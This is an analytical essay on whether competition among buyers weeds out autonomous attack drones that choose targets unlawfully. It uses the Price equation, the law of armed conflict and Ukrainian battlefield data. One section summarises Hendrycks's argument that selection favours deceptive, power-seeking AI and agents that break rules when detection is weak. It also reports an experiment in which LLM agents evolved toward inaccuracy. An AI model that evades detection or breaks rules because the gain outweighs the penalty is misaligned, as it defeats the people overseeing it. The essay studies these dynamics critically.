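# Whether competition eliminates or preserves autonomous weapons that choose targets unethically

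## Autonomous weapons and what makes their choice of targets unethical

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose an army can buy either of two small autonomous attack drones at about the same price. Each flies over a stretch of front, searches for enemy soldiers and vehicles, and dives on what it finds. One of them more often attacks people it should spare, such as a farmer on a tractor or a surrendering soldier. The question is which of the two the army will still be buying in five years.

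Whether competition eliminates autonomous weapons that choose targets unethically depends on what buyers and soldiers reward, and on whether anyone notices the wrongful strikes (attacks on people or objects that the attacker had no right to attack, or attacks that do excessive civilian harm). It also depends on who bears the consequences of those strikes, and on rules that keep some designs out of the competition altogether. A drone that hits a tractor instead of a tank may lose to one that chooses targets better. But if the army counts only the vehicles it destroys, and nobody goes back to look at the tractor, the mistake may not count against the drone. The worse drone might even hit more tanks, if it attacks on weaker evidence. The first step is to specify which weapons are in question and what is wrong with the way some of them choose targets.

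### Which weapons are autonomous

Most definitions of autonomous weapons describe weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares three such definitions, from the US Defense Department, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the chair of the United Nations' expert group on the subject. These definitions don't require artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, searches for incoming threats, tracks them and fires on them with no input from its operator during the engagement.

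"Selecting a target" also involves less than the phrase suggests. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a shorter essay by Sari, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and picks up radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. People do much of the choosing before launch. They judge that active hostile radars are military objects, compile the library and set how close a match must be, leaving the weapon to find the particular radar. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, can do more of the choosing. It is trained beforehand on what a type of target looks like and compares camera images with that, so it uses appearance as a proxy for the features that matter in law.

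Armed forces have used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC says these limits are loosening. A weapon that searches a town for trucks or people raises much harder questions than a missile-defence gun such as Phalanx does.

Many military drones fall outside the definition. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video, picks the target and fires. Terminal guidance takes over only the end of the flight: an operator marks a truck on the screen, the radio link drops, and software steers the drone through the last stretch to that same truck. The choice was still the operator's. Other software only recommends targets. It may sift through drone footage and intercepted calls and produce a list, but it applies no force,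 and someone has to decide to act on the list. (How much that person really decides, with a few seconds for each name, is another matter.)

It can be unclear whether a person or the weapon chose a target. In September 2026 the chair of the UN group said, according to a UN transcript, that the choice belongs to the people planning an attack if they have picked out a group of targets, such as one particular formation. If they have only named a class of targets and the system finds the members, the system is choosing. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case that is hard to classify this way. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is hard to say whether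 anyone chose those tanks. The chair also recorded that a system should be classified by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that pilots normally fly by hand would count as an autonomous weapon if it can also hunt alone.

A second way to classify weapons is by the person's role during an attack. A person must approve each attack when there is a human in the loop, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous because it will attack if the supervisor does nothing, and the supervision is limited by how much time the supervisor has and how well they can see the scene. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Tan notes that this phrase has no agreed definition.

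### The law on choosing targets

The law of armed conflict places duties on people, including those who build, buy and launch a machine. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, which protects civilians. A related rule protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC (2026) has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people may attack these soldiers. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage expected. Attackers must also take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, including checking what the target is.

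Autonomy causes the most legal trouble with that check. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari's Lieber Institute essay breaks this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, judging how reliable the information is, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the intended target. People can finish all four before launch if a person has picked the target, but not if the weapon picks it. For example, an operator can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objects, but can't confirm in advance that the object the sensor detects will be a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

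The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal judgements, so whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it could make, over its whole area and period of operation, will be lawful. It therefore wants tight limits on target types, duration and area. Sari objects that at the moment of activation there is nothing yet to classify. Taken literally, the ICRC's principle would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a position the ICRC itself does not take.

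Sari seems right that some of the checking has to happen inside the machine. But this works much better for recognising a radar than for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, which, as Sari accepts, current systems are widely thought unable to do. A designer can avoid the problem by handing the decision back to a person, which is slower, or by programming the weapon to break off whenever an attack might harm civilians or their property. Breaking off is technically the easiest solution, but a drone built this way passes up attacks that a less careful rival makes.

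### Four faults

The most familiar fault is misidentification, where the system mistakes civilians for combatants. For example, a drone's software might classify a metal tube that a man is carrying as a rifle. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the UN group that recognising lawful human targets is immensely more difficult than recognising tanks or munitions. Better cameras would solve only part of this problem. The philosopher Robert Sparrow notes that in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and that a badly wounded soldier can look much like one lying in ambush. But in *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) grants that the task is far easier against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a confined area, and that machines might come to do it more reliably than people.

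The share of a weapon's targets that are wrong depends on the mix of combatants and civilians in the area as well as on the software. A hypothetical system might recognise 95 of every 100 combatants and wrongly flag 1 of every 100 civilians. Among 10,000 people, half of them combatants, it would flag 4,750 combatants and 50 civilians, so about 1% of its targets would be wrong. In a town where only 100 of the 10,000 people are combatants, the same software would flag 95 combatants and 99 civilians, so more than half of its targets would be people it must not attack.

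A weapon can also recognise everything correctly and still attack the wrong people because its target criteria are wrong. Suppose operators set a drone to attack any man of fighting age in a certain district. Being of fighting age does not make a man a combatant, so the criterion is unlawful. The mistake is in the target profile that people wrote, and better sensors would make matters worse because the drone would find more of these men.

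A different fault lies in the level of civilian harm that a system accepts. For example, a drone might correctly identify a lone rifleman on the roof of an apartment block, correctly estimate that the strike will kill fifteen residents, and attack because its operators have set a limit of twenty civilian deaths for every target. Proportionality requires weighing the harm against what this particular attack would gain, which depends on how much the target matters and whether there is some other way to deal with it. A limit that might be defensible for a missile battery is far too high for one rifleman. People can honestly disagree about where "excessive" begins, so this fault is harder to pin down than a misidentified target.

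Finally, suppose none of this goes wrong. The drone finds an enemy soldier at his post, with no civilians nearby, and kills him. A human soldier could lawfully have shot the same man, but many people think something is wrong with the killing because no human judged that he should die. Sparrow makes one of the more careful philosophical arguments that they are right.

### The argument from respect

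Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account of why war has moral limits at all. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Even in war, people who kill owe respect to those they attack. They must relate to them as persons, and may not treat them merely as part of a situation to be dealt with.
2. Distinction and proportionality rest on this respect. To ask whether someone is a legitimate target is to acknowledge that he may have a right not to be attacked.
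3. The relationship has to hold between whoever decides on the attack and the person attacked.
4. When an autonomous weapon picks its target, no person decides whether that individual lives or dies, so the relationship is missing.
5. Using the weapon therefore fails to respect the people it kills, however accurately it tells soldiers from civilians.

The weak point is the fourth premise, which treats the robot as the killer. The obvious reply is that a drone is a tool. The officer who releases it is the killer, and the relationship that matters is between her and the people she means to kill. She does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away, and few people think this alone makes the missile an immoral weapon.

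Sparrow accepts much of this reply and makes a more modest claim. What counts as respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes the enemy no suffering. If most people see sending a robot to kill someone as a similar expression of contempt, then the officer does stand in a relationship of disrespect to her victims. Sparrow thinks this is enough to support a ban.

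The fallback survives the tool objection, but it makes the wrong depend on how people feel about these weapons, and those feelings can change. If armies use autonomous weapons for twenty years and the public gets used to them, the convention may disappear, along with much of the argument. Competition might then both keep such weapons in service and weaken one of the reasons for objecting to them.

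According to a rival view, accuracy is nearly all that matters. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines feel no fear or anger and can be exposed to more risk while confirming a target, so they may one day kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, in which case using them would be the ethical choice. Sparrow answers that this works only if the number of civilian deaths is the sole consideration. He argues that nobody may negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants on the ground that other soldiers kill three. This is a fair point about negligence, but it is less persuasive to someone living where the fighting is, who might well prefer the lower rate.

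Governments have mostly avoided the question. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the UN group agreed in September 2026 on a text that requires human control and judgment as a means of complying with international law but drops an earlier reference to ethical considerations. In November, A News reports, states postponed the decision on binding rules and gave the group two more years.

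### What an accuracy test can register

An army that compares drones before buying will probably test their accuracy. It might set out dummy tanks, civilian cars, and figures with and without rifles, then record what each drone attacks. Such a test can expose misidentification, at least if wrong hits lower a drone's score and the mix of targets resembles what the drone will encounter in combat.

The other faults are harder to catch this way. A drone set to attack all men of fighting age gets a perfect score if the people running the test label the figures by the same rule. The test can catch the fault only if they label the figures by the law instead. With civilian harm, a test can show whether the drone's estimate of fifteen deaths was about right, but not whether fifteen was too many, because that is a judgement about the rifleman's military value as a target.

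Counting hits and misses doesn't show whether a person judged each killing. Two drones can attack the same targets and earn the same score, one with an operator approving every strike and the other with nobody watching. Selection is the process in which some designs are bought, copied or kept more than others because of their features. If buyers go by accuracy, selection can work against a drone that mistakes tubes for rifles, but not against the absence of human judgement itself. It may even favour that absence, because an operator takes time to approve each attack and some of the targets will have moved by then.

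## How selection keeps or removes a feature of a weapon

Selection can leave an army with careless drones even if no one chose carelessness. It can act on a feature only if the members of a population differ (variation), some do better than others because of those differences (differential success), and later members resemble the earlier ones they came from (retention). The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions in 1970 for living things, but they apply to almost anything that people copy.

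Attack drones easily meet these conditions. Some makers' software requires more evidence than others' before it attacks, armies order more of some designs than of others, and next year's version reuses much of last year's code. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that retention requires only some similarity between one version and the next, however it comes about. If a firm trains a new recognition model from scratch but uses the same images and simulator, the new model will probably make many of the old one's mistakes.

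According to *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020), a full description of selection specifies four things: the units that succeed or fail, the arena in which they compete, the character of interest and the measure of success. For an army buying drones, the units could be drone designs, and the arena could be that army's purchases. The character would be the number of wrongful strikes per sortie, and the measure of success would be a design's share of orders.

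Selection can also act on other units. A battalion may keep the software version that worked last month and delete the rest. Several manufacturers may license one recognition model, which then spreads or disappears across many airframes. Firms go bankrupt, armies drop doctrines (such as a rule that drones may hunt for targets on their own beyond a certain river), and states occasionally lose wars so badly that their ways of fighting disappear. Training a single model is a different process from selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the development of one organism, and selection to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy.

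A feature can also remain in use after the firm that introduced it fails. Boudry and Friederich (2024) point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that companies often build products from their competitors' ideas. If rivals have already copied a setting that makes a weapon fire too readily, the original firm's bankruptcy does little to remove it.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a compact way to write down what selection does. In Gardner's version, slightly simplified, the equation is:

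ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a design's number of wrongful strikes per sortie, and E(z) is the average of z across the drones the army buys. A design's relative success, w, is its share of the next round's orders divided by its share of this round's. Δz is the change in a design's own rate of wrongful strikes between the two rounds.

The average rate of wrongful strikes can change for two reasons, which Gardner calls selection and transmission. The selection term, a covariance, is positive if designs that make more wrongful strikes win more orders, and negative if they win fewer. The transmission term covers changes to the designs themselves between rounds, including deliberate redesign, retraining on new data and accidental bugs. Making a drone break off more often when it is unsure lowers this term, while loosening its attack threshold to get more hits raises it.

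In the next round, each design's share of orders is its old share multiplied by w, and its wrongful-strike rate is z + Δz. The new average rate is therefore E(w × z) + E(w × Δz), and the change in the average is this sum minus the old average, E(z). Because w averages exactly 1, E(w × z) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z. The remaining term, E(w × Δz), is the transmission term.

Gardner stresses that the equation does not predict anything, since it follows from definitions alone. It is useful because it separates selection from changes that occur in copying, which can produce the same trend. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) illustrates this with simulated populations of 1,000 singers who learn songs from the previous generation. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attract more learners. In another, learners pick their teachers at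 random but forget some of what they learn, which makes the songs a little simpler. In the third, singers with the most intricate songs attract the most learners, but the learners forget so much that the songs still get simpler. Song complexity falls almost identically in all three over 20 generations, although selection favours simple songs in the first, has no effect in the second and favours intricate songs in the third.

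If an army's drones kill fewer civilians every year, buyers may be dropping the worst designs, or engineers may be fixing the drones while buyers go on preferring the more reckless ones. In the second case, civilian deaths could rise again as soon as the engineers start working on something else.

### Two designs in competition

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an army reorders drones every few months. It orders each design in proportion to the design's current market share times its selection score, the measure the army uses to choose designs. The score here is hits per sortie, though real purchasing scores are more complicated. Design A scores 0.60 and makes no wrongful strikes. Design B attacks on weaker evidence, scores 0.66 and makes one wrongful strike per 20 sorties.

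Each design starts with half the orders. Every round, the ratio of B's orders to A's grows by a factor of 0.66/0.60, or 1.1. After 10 rounds the ratio is about 2.6 to 1, so B holds 72% of orders. After 20 rounds B holds 87%. This happens even though nobody in the example wants wrongful strikes, because wrongful strikes aren't counted in the score.

The army's drones start with an average of 25 wrongful strikes per 1,000 sorties. In the Price equation, the selection term adds about 1.2 to this average in the first round, and selection raises it to 44 by round 20. If B's maker issues an update before the second round that cuts B's rate from 50 to 40 per 1,000 without reducing its hits, the transmission term is about −5.2 and the average falls to 21, even though B has gained market share. A cut of about 5% would have cancelled that round's selection. Redesign can therefore have a much larger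 effect than selection, if someone at the firm knows about the wrongful strikes and has a reason to fix them.

The example assumes that the careless drone gets more hits. This is plausible when hits and wrongful strikes have a common cause. For instance, a drone with a low threshold for attacking will attack more tanks, but also more tractors. Buyers who select for hits then get more wrongful strikes too.

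Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of effect with language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up populations of 20 AI agents that answered difficult arithmetic questions for pay. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable survivors.

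In one market, agents earned 100 units for each answer and paid a fine of 500 if it was wrong. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%. This payment rule did not depend on accuracy, and the agents never learned what it was. But agents that wrote less also did less working-out, and the correlation between answer length and accuracy was 0.82. In a control group without payments, where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, so the copying process was not making the agents worse by itself. The rise in the control group was not statistically significant.

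Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that length and accuracy go together there. Their experiment can't show how closely hits and wrongful strikes go together in a real drone. The link is probably weaker for a drone that targets radars than for one that targets riflemen in a town.

### The elimination condition

Now suppose the army penalises wrongful strikes. Let b be B's advantage in score and h the number of extra wrongful strikes it makes per sortie. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrongful strikes that someone notices and traces to the weapon's design. Finally, c is the penalty for each traced strike, measured in hits. Penalties then lower B's score by d × c × h more per sortie than they lower A's. B loses ground when this exceeds its advantage:

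d × c × h > b

This inequality is the elimination condition. In the example, b is 0.06 and h is 0.05, so d × c must exceed 1.2. Over 1,000 sorties by each design, B gets 60 more hits than A and makes 50 wrongful strikes. If the army traces one wrongful strike in ten, the penalties for those five strikes must together outweigh the 60 extra hits, so each penalty must outweigh more than 12 hits. If the army traces only one in a hundred, each must outweigh more than 120.

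The penalty can be anything that makes the army less likely to order the design, such as losing points or an ally's funding. But it has to reach whoever places the orders. If the foreign ministry compensates a farmer's family and the procurement office never hears about it, B's score doesn't change. The score also stays the same if an inquiry finds that the drone killed the farmer but blames the operator.

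Pilgrim and colleagues detected and fined every wrong answer in their accuracy market, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make money. If they had checked only a random tenth of the answers, the expected fine for a wrong answer would have been 50 units and the payment 100, so an agent that got everything wrong would still have made a profit.

Even when the condition holds, B can take a long time to disappear. The table shows its share of orders in four versions of the example, each starting from 50%.

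| Version | Change per round in the ratio of B's orders to A's | B's share after 10 rounds | B's share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | × 1.10 | 72% | 87% |
| d × c = 1.2 | × 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| d × c = 2 | × 0.93 | 33% | 20% |
| No penalty, but B scores only 0.57 | × 0.95 | 37% | 26% |

These speeds assume that orders follow market share times score. An army that gave its whole contract to the highest scorer would drop the loser after one round. The elimination condition would be the same, though, because it depends only on which design scores higher after the army subtracts the penalties.

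### Where the condition holds easily, and where it fails

In the bottom row of the table, B gets fewer hits because it is careless. This could easily happen, since a one-way attack drone that dives on a tractor can no longer hit a tank. If b is negative, the condition holds even when nobody traces any wrongful strikes, and competition works against B without outside help. This is the most hopeful case for relying on the market to solve the problem.

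If b is exactly zero, any penalty turns selection against B, though a tiny one would take a very long time to have much effect. With no penalty, B's share doesn't tend to rise or fall, and the design survives or disappears by chance.

The condition compares designs with each other, so it does not help with a fault that they all share. Suppose A and B both license a recognition model that can't tell a surrendering soldier from one who is still fighting. Both then attack surrendering soldiers equally often, so penalties lower their scores by the same amount. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the variance of the character multiplied by the slope of the line relating success to that character. Here the variance is zero, so the term is zero however harsh the penalties are.

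Selection can't remove a fault that all the competing weapons share. Harsh penalties for the fault would still give each maker a reason to be the first to fix it, and a fix would create the variation that selection needs. The army could also compare its autonomous drones with remotely piloted ones, since the absence of human judgement is a shared fault when autonomous weapons are compared only with one another.

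A design's share of orders can also grow within every army while its share across all armies falls. Gardner notes that the selection term splits into selection within groups and selection between groups. Within each army, B may beat A because it gets more hits. Between armies, those that rely on B may lose allies or provoke more resistance, and end up with fewer drones of any kind. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, but procurement rounds come every few months, while defeats large enough to discredit an army's choice of weapons are rare, so the advantage within armies has far more opportunities to build up.

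These designs compete only if the army is willing to consider them, and it can first require them to pass a safety test or a weapons review (a state's check that it can lawfully use a weapon, made before using it). If B fails, it is excluded despite its advantage in hits, and nobody has to wait for it to kill civilians and then trace the deaths to it.

The gate removes a fault only if it catches it. Suppose B has a 5% chance of making a wrongful strike on each test sortie, and the army rejects any drone that makes one. B will pass a 20-sortie test 36% of the time and a 60-sortie test 5% of the time. If a fault shows up only once in 1,000 sorties, the drone will pass the 60-sortie test 94% of the time. The elimination condition also still applies among the designs that pass. If the army tolerates two wrongful strikes per 100 sorties, and careless designs get more hits, orders will go to the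 designs just under the limit.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the theory of selection to AI in general. He argues that companies and armies that hand more of their work to AI will outperform those that don't, so competition pushes them to hand over more and check less. Among the systems they adopt, he expects those with weaker constraints to generally do better because they have more options. He compares an AI agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught, or to risk getting caught if the fines will not exceed the profits. The less constrained agent may seldom break the law, but it has an advantage whenever breaking the law is profitable.

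Careful developers can't prevent this just by building careful AI, because someone else will build careless AI and it will spread. Hendrycks expects that after enough generations, the most widespread systems will be deceptive, power-seeking and selfish. A system is selfish in this sense if its behavior spreads its own design at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

Comparing fines with profits is nearly the same as applying the elimination condition, with d × c × h as the expected fine and b as the profit. Hendrycks also accepts that detection matters, writing that people will copy the most effective systems even if those systems use illegal methods, as long as the bad behaviour goes unnoticed.

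Extra options give an agent an advantage only if it uses them well. A drone that is free to attack anything with wheels has more options than a cautious one, but it may use half its attacks on tractors. The argument about options therefore works better for a planner that can tell when breaking a rule will help it than for a recognition system that breaks rules by mistake.

Hendrycks gives a good historical example of competition eroding a safety property. Early AI programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers replaced them with neural networks that even their makers don't fully understand, largely because the networks performed better. This shows that competition can reduce people's control over a technology, but not that it makes the technology selfish.

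### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI, but object that the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. In the wild, selection usually favors selfishness, because an animal that protects itself and grabs resources tends to leave more offspring. Breeders can select for the opposite. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. This process also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, and it produces friendly animals. Boudry and Friederich call this human control of reproduction domestication, and they think AI is still domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release.

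They also deny that fierce competition between firms must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and a disaster can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Hendrycks anticipates something like this reply and sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. He argues that people who are nominally in charge choose whatever keeps them competitive, so competition in practice determines their choices. Boudry and Friederich answer that Hendrycks may define natural selection this broadly, but then he can't infer that it produces selfishness, because the evidence for that comes from cases where nobody was choosing.

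Boudry and Friederich seem to have the stronger argument about selfishness. If customers reliably avoid AI systems that grab resources, competition for customers will not favour those systems, but this requires customers to recognise the trait. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios from uncontrolled "ecosystem" ones, but think that even breeding can go wrong. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. The drone with the one-in-1,000 fault is a simple example of this problem, and it involves no attempt to deceive testers.

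### Breeders who want the wrong thing

People select autonomous weapons, much as breeders select domesticated animals. Drones do not reproduce, and officials and commanders decide which ones to buy. A drone that mistakes farmers for soldiers stays in production only if those buyers keep choosing it.

Boudry and Friederich warn against treating "domesticated" as another word for "safe". They give the example of a military that selects whichever AI systems are most lethal. Such systems would be domesticated in their sense. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry (2025) remarks that a state might want killer robots that eliminate any target it chooses, but not ones that would kill their own makers. That preference would protect the makers, but not a farmer on the enemy's side of the front.

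The comparison with aviation fails at the same point. Airline passengers buy the tickets and also die in the crashes, so their interest in staying alive affects which airlines prosper. Crashes are also very hard to hide. In the elimination condition, d is close to 1 and c can be large enough to bankrupt a company. The people a drone wrongly kills do not buy drones, so their deaths will not affect purchases unless voters, allies, courts or the army's own soldiers take up their cause.

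Hendrycks is right that competition leaves buyers less free than they appear. An army might prefer weapon A but buy B because it feels unable to give up 10% more hits while the enemy buys B. The army would still see this as a deliberate decision. Game theorists study this pressure in models of arms races.

Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, where breeders aim at a particular trait, and unconscious selection, where they change a breed merely by favouring certain animals. This distinction seems to describe weapons buyers better than a comparison with either wild nature or careful breeding. An army can select methodically for hits while unconsciously selecting for wrongful strikes. It compares scores and buys the better drone, and over several years its fleet becomes more reckless than anyone asked for. The token market in Pilgrim and colleagues'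 experiment worked in much the same way.

Unlike nature, a breeder can choose to reward something else. The agents in that experiment's two markets started out equally inaccurate, and the payment rule determined whether they finished at 94% or 10%. If a procurement officer learns of one in ten wrongful strikes by design B, changing the rule would mean deducting more than 12 hits from its score for each one the officer learns of, probably while the front is short of drones.

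## What jamming and speed reward on the battlefield

In Ukraine, radio jamming brings down so many drones that both armies have rewarded almost anything that helps a drone get through. A drone that crashes on the way to the front hits no targets, however well it can tell soldiers from civilians. One solution is to let the drone finish the attack without its operator. How much this reduces human control depends on how much of the attack the drone has to do alone.

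### Why radio links fail

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter carrying explosives. Its pilot steers it into the target by radio, wearing goggles that show live video from its camera.

A jammer transmits powerful noise on the frequencies the drone uses. Radio signals weaken with distance, so the noise drowns out the pilot's commands near the end of an attack, when the drone may be kilometres from its pilot but only a few hundred metres from the jammer. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an interview study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200–300 metres around a valuable target. Drones often lose their link in the last few seconds, when steering matters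 most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disable Ukrainian drones.

Terminal guidance solves much of this problem because the operator chooses the target before the link fails. The Ukrainian TFL-1 system steers the drone through the last 400–500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. An operator can therefore lock on from outside a jammer's 300-metre range, and jamming within that range then makes little difference.

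### How much guidance adds

Most public figures on hit rates come from people who fly, command or sell these drones, and the figures vary a lot. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept count while volunteering with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025. The warhead detonated on target in 43% of sorties and enemy jamming defeated 31%, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet*. The success rate fell to 20–30% when he included missions the team called off before launch. A Ukrainian official said in a 2024 Reuters story carried by The Christian Science Monitor that most FPV units hit 30–50% of their targets, and that new pilots hit as few as 10%.

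CSIS puts the success rate of drones with guidance at around 70–80%, compared with 10–20% without it. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they are estimates rather than trial results, and some of the companies sell guidance systems. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises an article in that magazine, reports that developers also claimed about 80%. The commander of a National Guard drone unit that had tested the technology reported mixed results.

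Jajcay's count allows a rough check of CSIS's figures. If guidance had turned every sortie lost to enemy jamming into a hit, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. That is close to the rate CSIS gives for guided drones, but the team's rate would have less than doubled, whereas CSIS's figures imply at least a 3.5-fold increase. Guidance also makes up for poor piloting, so inexperienced teams probably gain more than Jajcay's would have.

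Even on Jajcay's figures, the guided drone could have an advantage of up to 0.31 hits per sortie, about five times the careless design's advantage in the earlier example (b = 0.06). An army that chooses drones by hits will quickly stop buying those that depend on an unprotected radio link.

These figures clearly show that jamming rewards terminal guidance when an operator still chooses the target. But they don't show how many more hits a drone would get if it chose targets too, and the extra gain could be small or even negative.

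Terminal guidance can also steer a drone into the wrong target. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. If an ambulance passed in front of the truck it was following, the drone might follow the ambulance instead.

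### How far target selection has spread

Terminal guidance has become common in about two years. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and, in 2026, fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has terminal guidance by default. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone.

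Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that both armies were in the early stages of testing them in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* concluded in June 2026 that no one had fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission from a goal alone, planning its own route and finding its own target. But a drone can meet the definition of an autonomous weapon even if people plan its route.

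The Russian V2U drone has an onboard computer that searches for targets and picks among them. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, so an operator could have been involved in their attacks, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem. CSIS describes as autonomous group behaviour an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. However, V2Us still had modems a month or two later, so the incident is weaker evidence of autonomy than a similar attack by the later version would be.

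Ukraine has also tried letting drones select targets. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that in 2024 ten quadcopters searched an area near Bakhmut with no video link and orders to attack whatever they recognised. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told *New Scientist*. Piloted drones sent in afterwards showed that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence of these deaths.

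Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that Ukraine did not expand the test because its defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, though officials were discussing whether to relax the ban. The ban may already be weakening in practice. An analyst says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a republished France 24 story, that Ukraine's Hornet drone can select its own target once it has entered Russian territory. If the analyst is right, the Hornet would count as an autonomous weapon on the UN chair's test of what a system can do, even if its crews always choose the target themselves.

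### A cable instead of a radio

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a thin glass cable, which unwinds as the drone flies and carries video to the pilot and commands back. The pilot can see the target and steer until impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War, when machine-learning drones proved difficult in 2024 and early 2025, both armies expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share of drones that use a cable at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that cable-guided drones are in wide use.

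The cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. The drone can't fly further than the cable reaches, and the cable can snag on a tree or break. Jajcay found fibre-optic drones considerably harder to fly, and noted that a pilot who abandons one attack run can't make another.

| Design | Who chooses the target | Can the operator stop the attack in the last seconds? | Main weakness |
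|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-piloted | Operator | Yes, unless the link fails | Jamming |
| Fibre-optic | Operator | Yes, unless the cable breaks | Weight, range and snagging |
| Terminal guidance | Operator | Only if the link survives | The lock may slip to another object |
| Autonomous target selection | Software | Only if the drone has a working link | The software may choose the wrong target |

Every design except the radio-piloted drone can complete an attack under heavy jamming. An army that only wants to get past the jammers can therefore still let a person choose the target. Jamming gives armies a reason to stop relying on the radio link, but it gives them a reason to remove the person only if that link is the only way to keep one involved.

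This can happen when the target is far away and moving. Suppose an army wants to attack supply trucks 100 kilometres behind the front, but its radio link to the drone fails after 30. No cable will reach that far, and an operator can't lock onto a truck that nobody can see. The army could pick a fuel depot before launch, since the depot will still be there when the drone arrives. For the trucks, it would need to restore the link (by satellite, for example), let the drone choose its target, or give up the attack.

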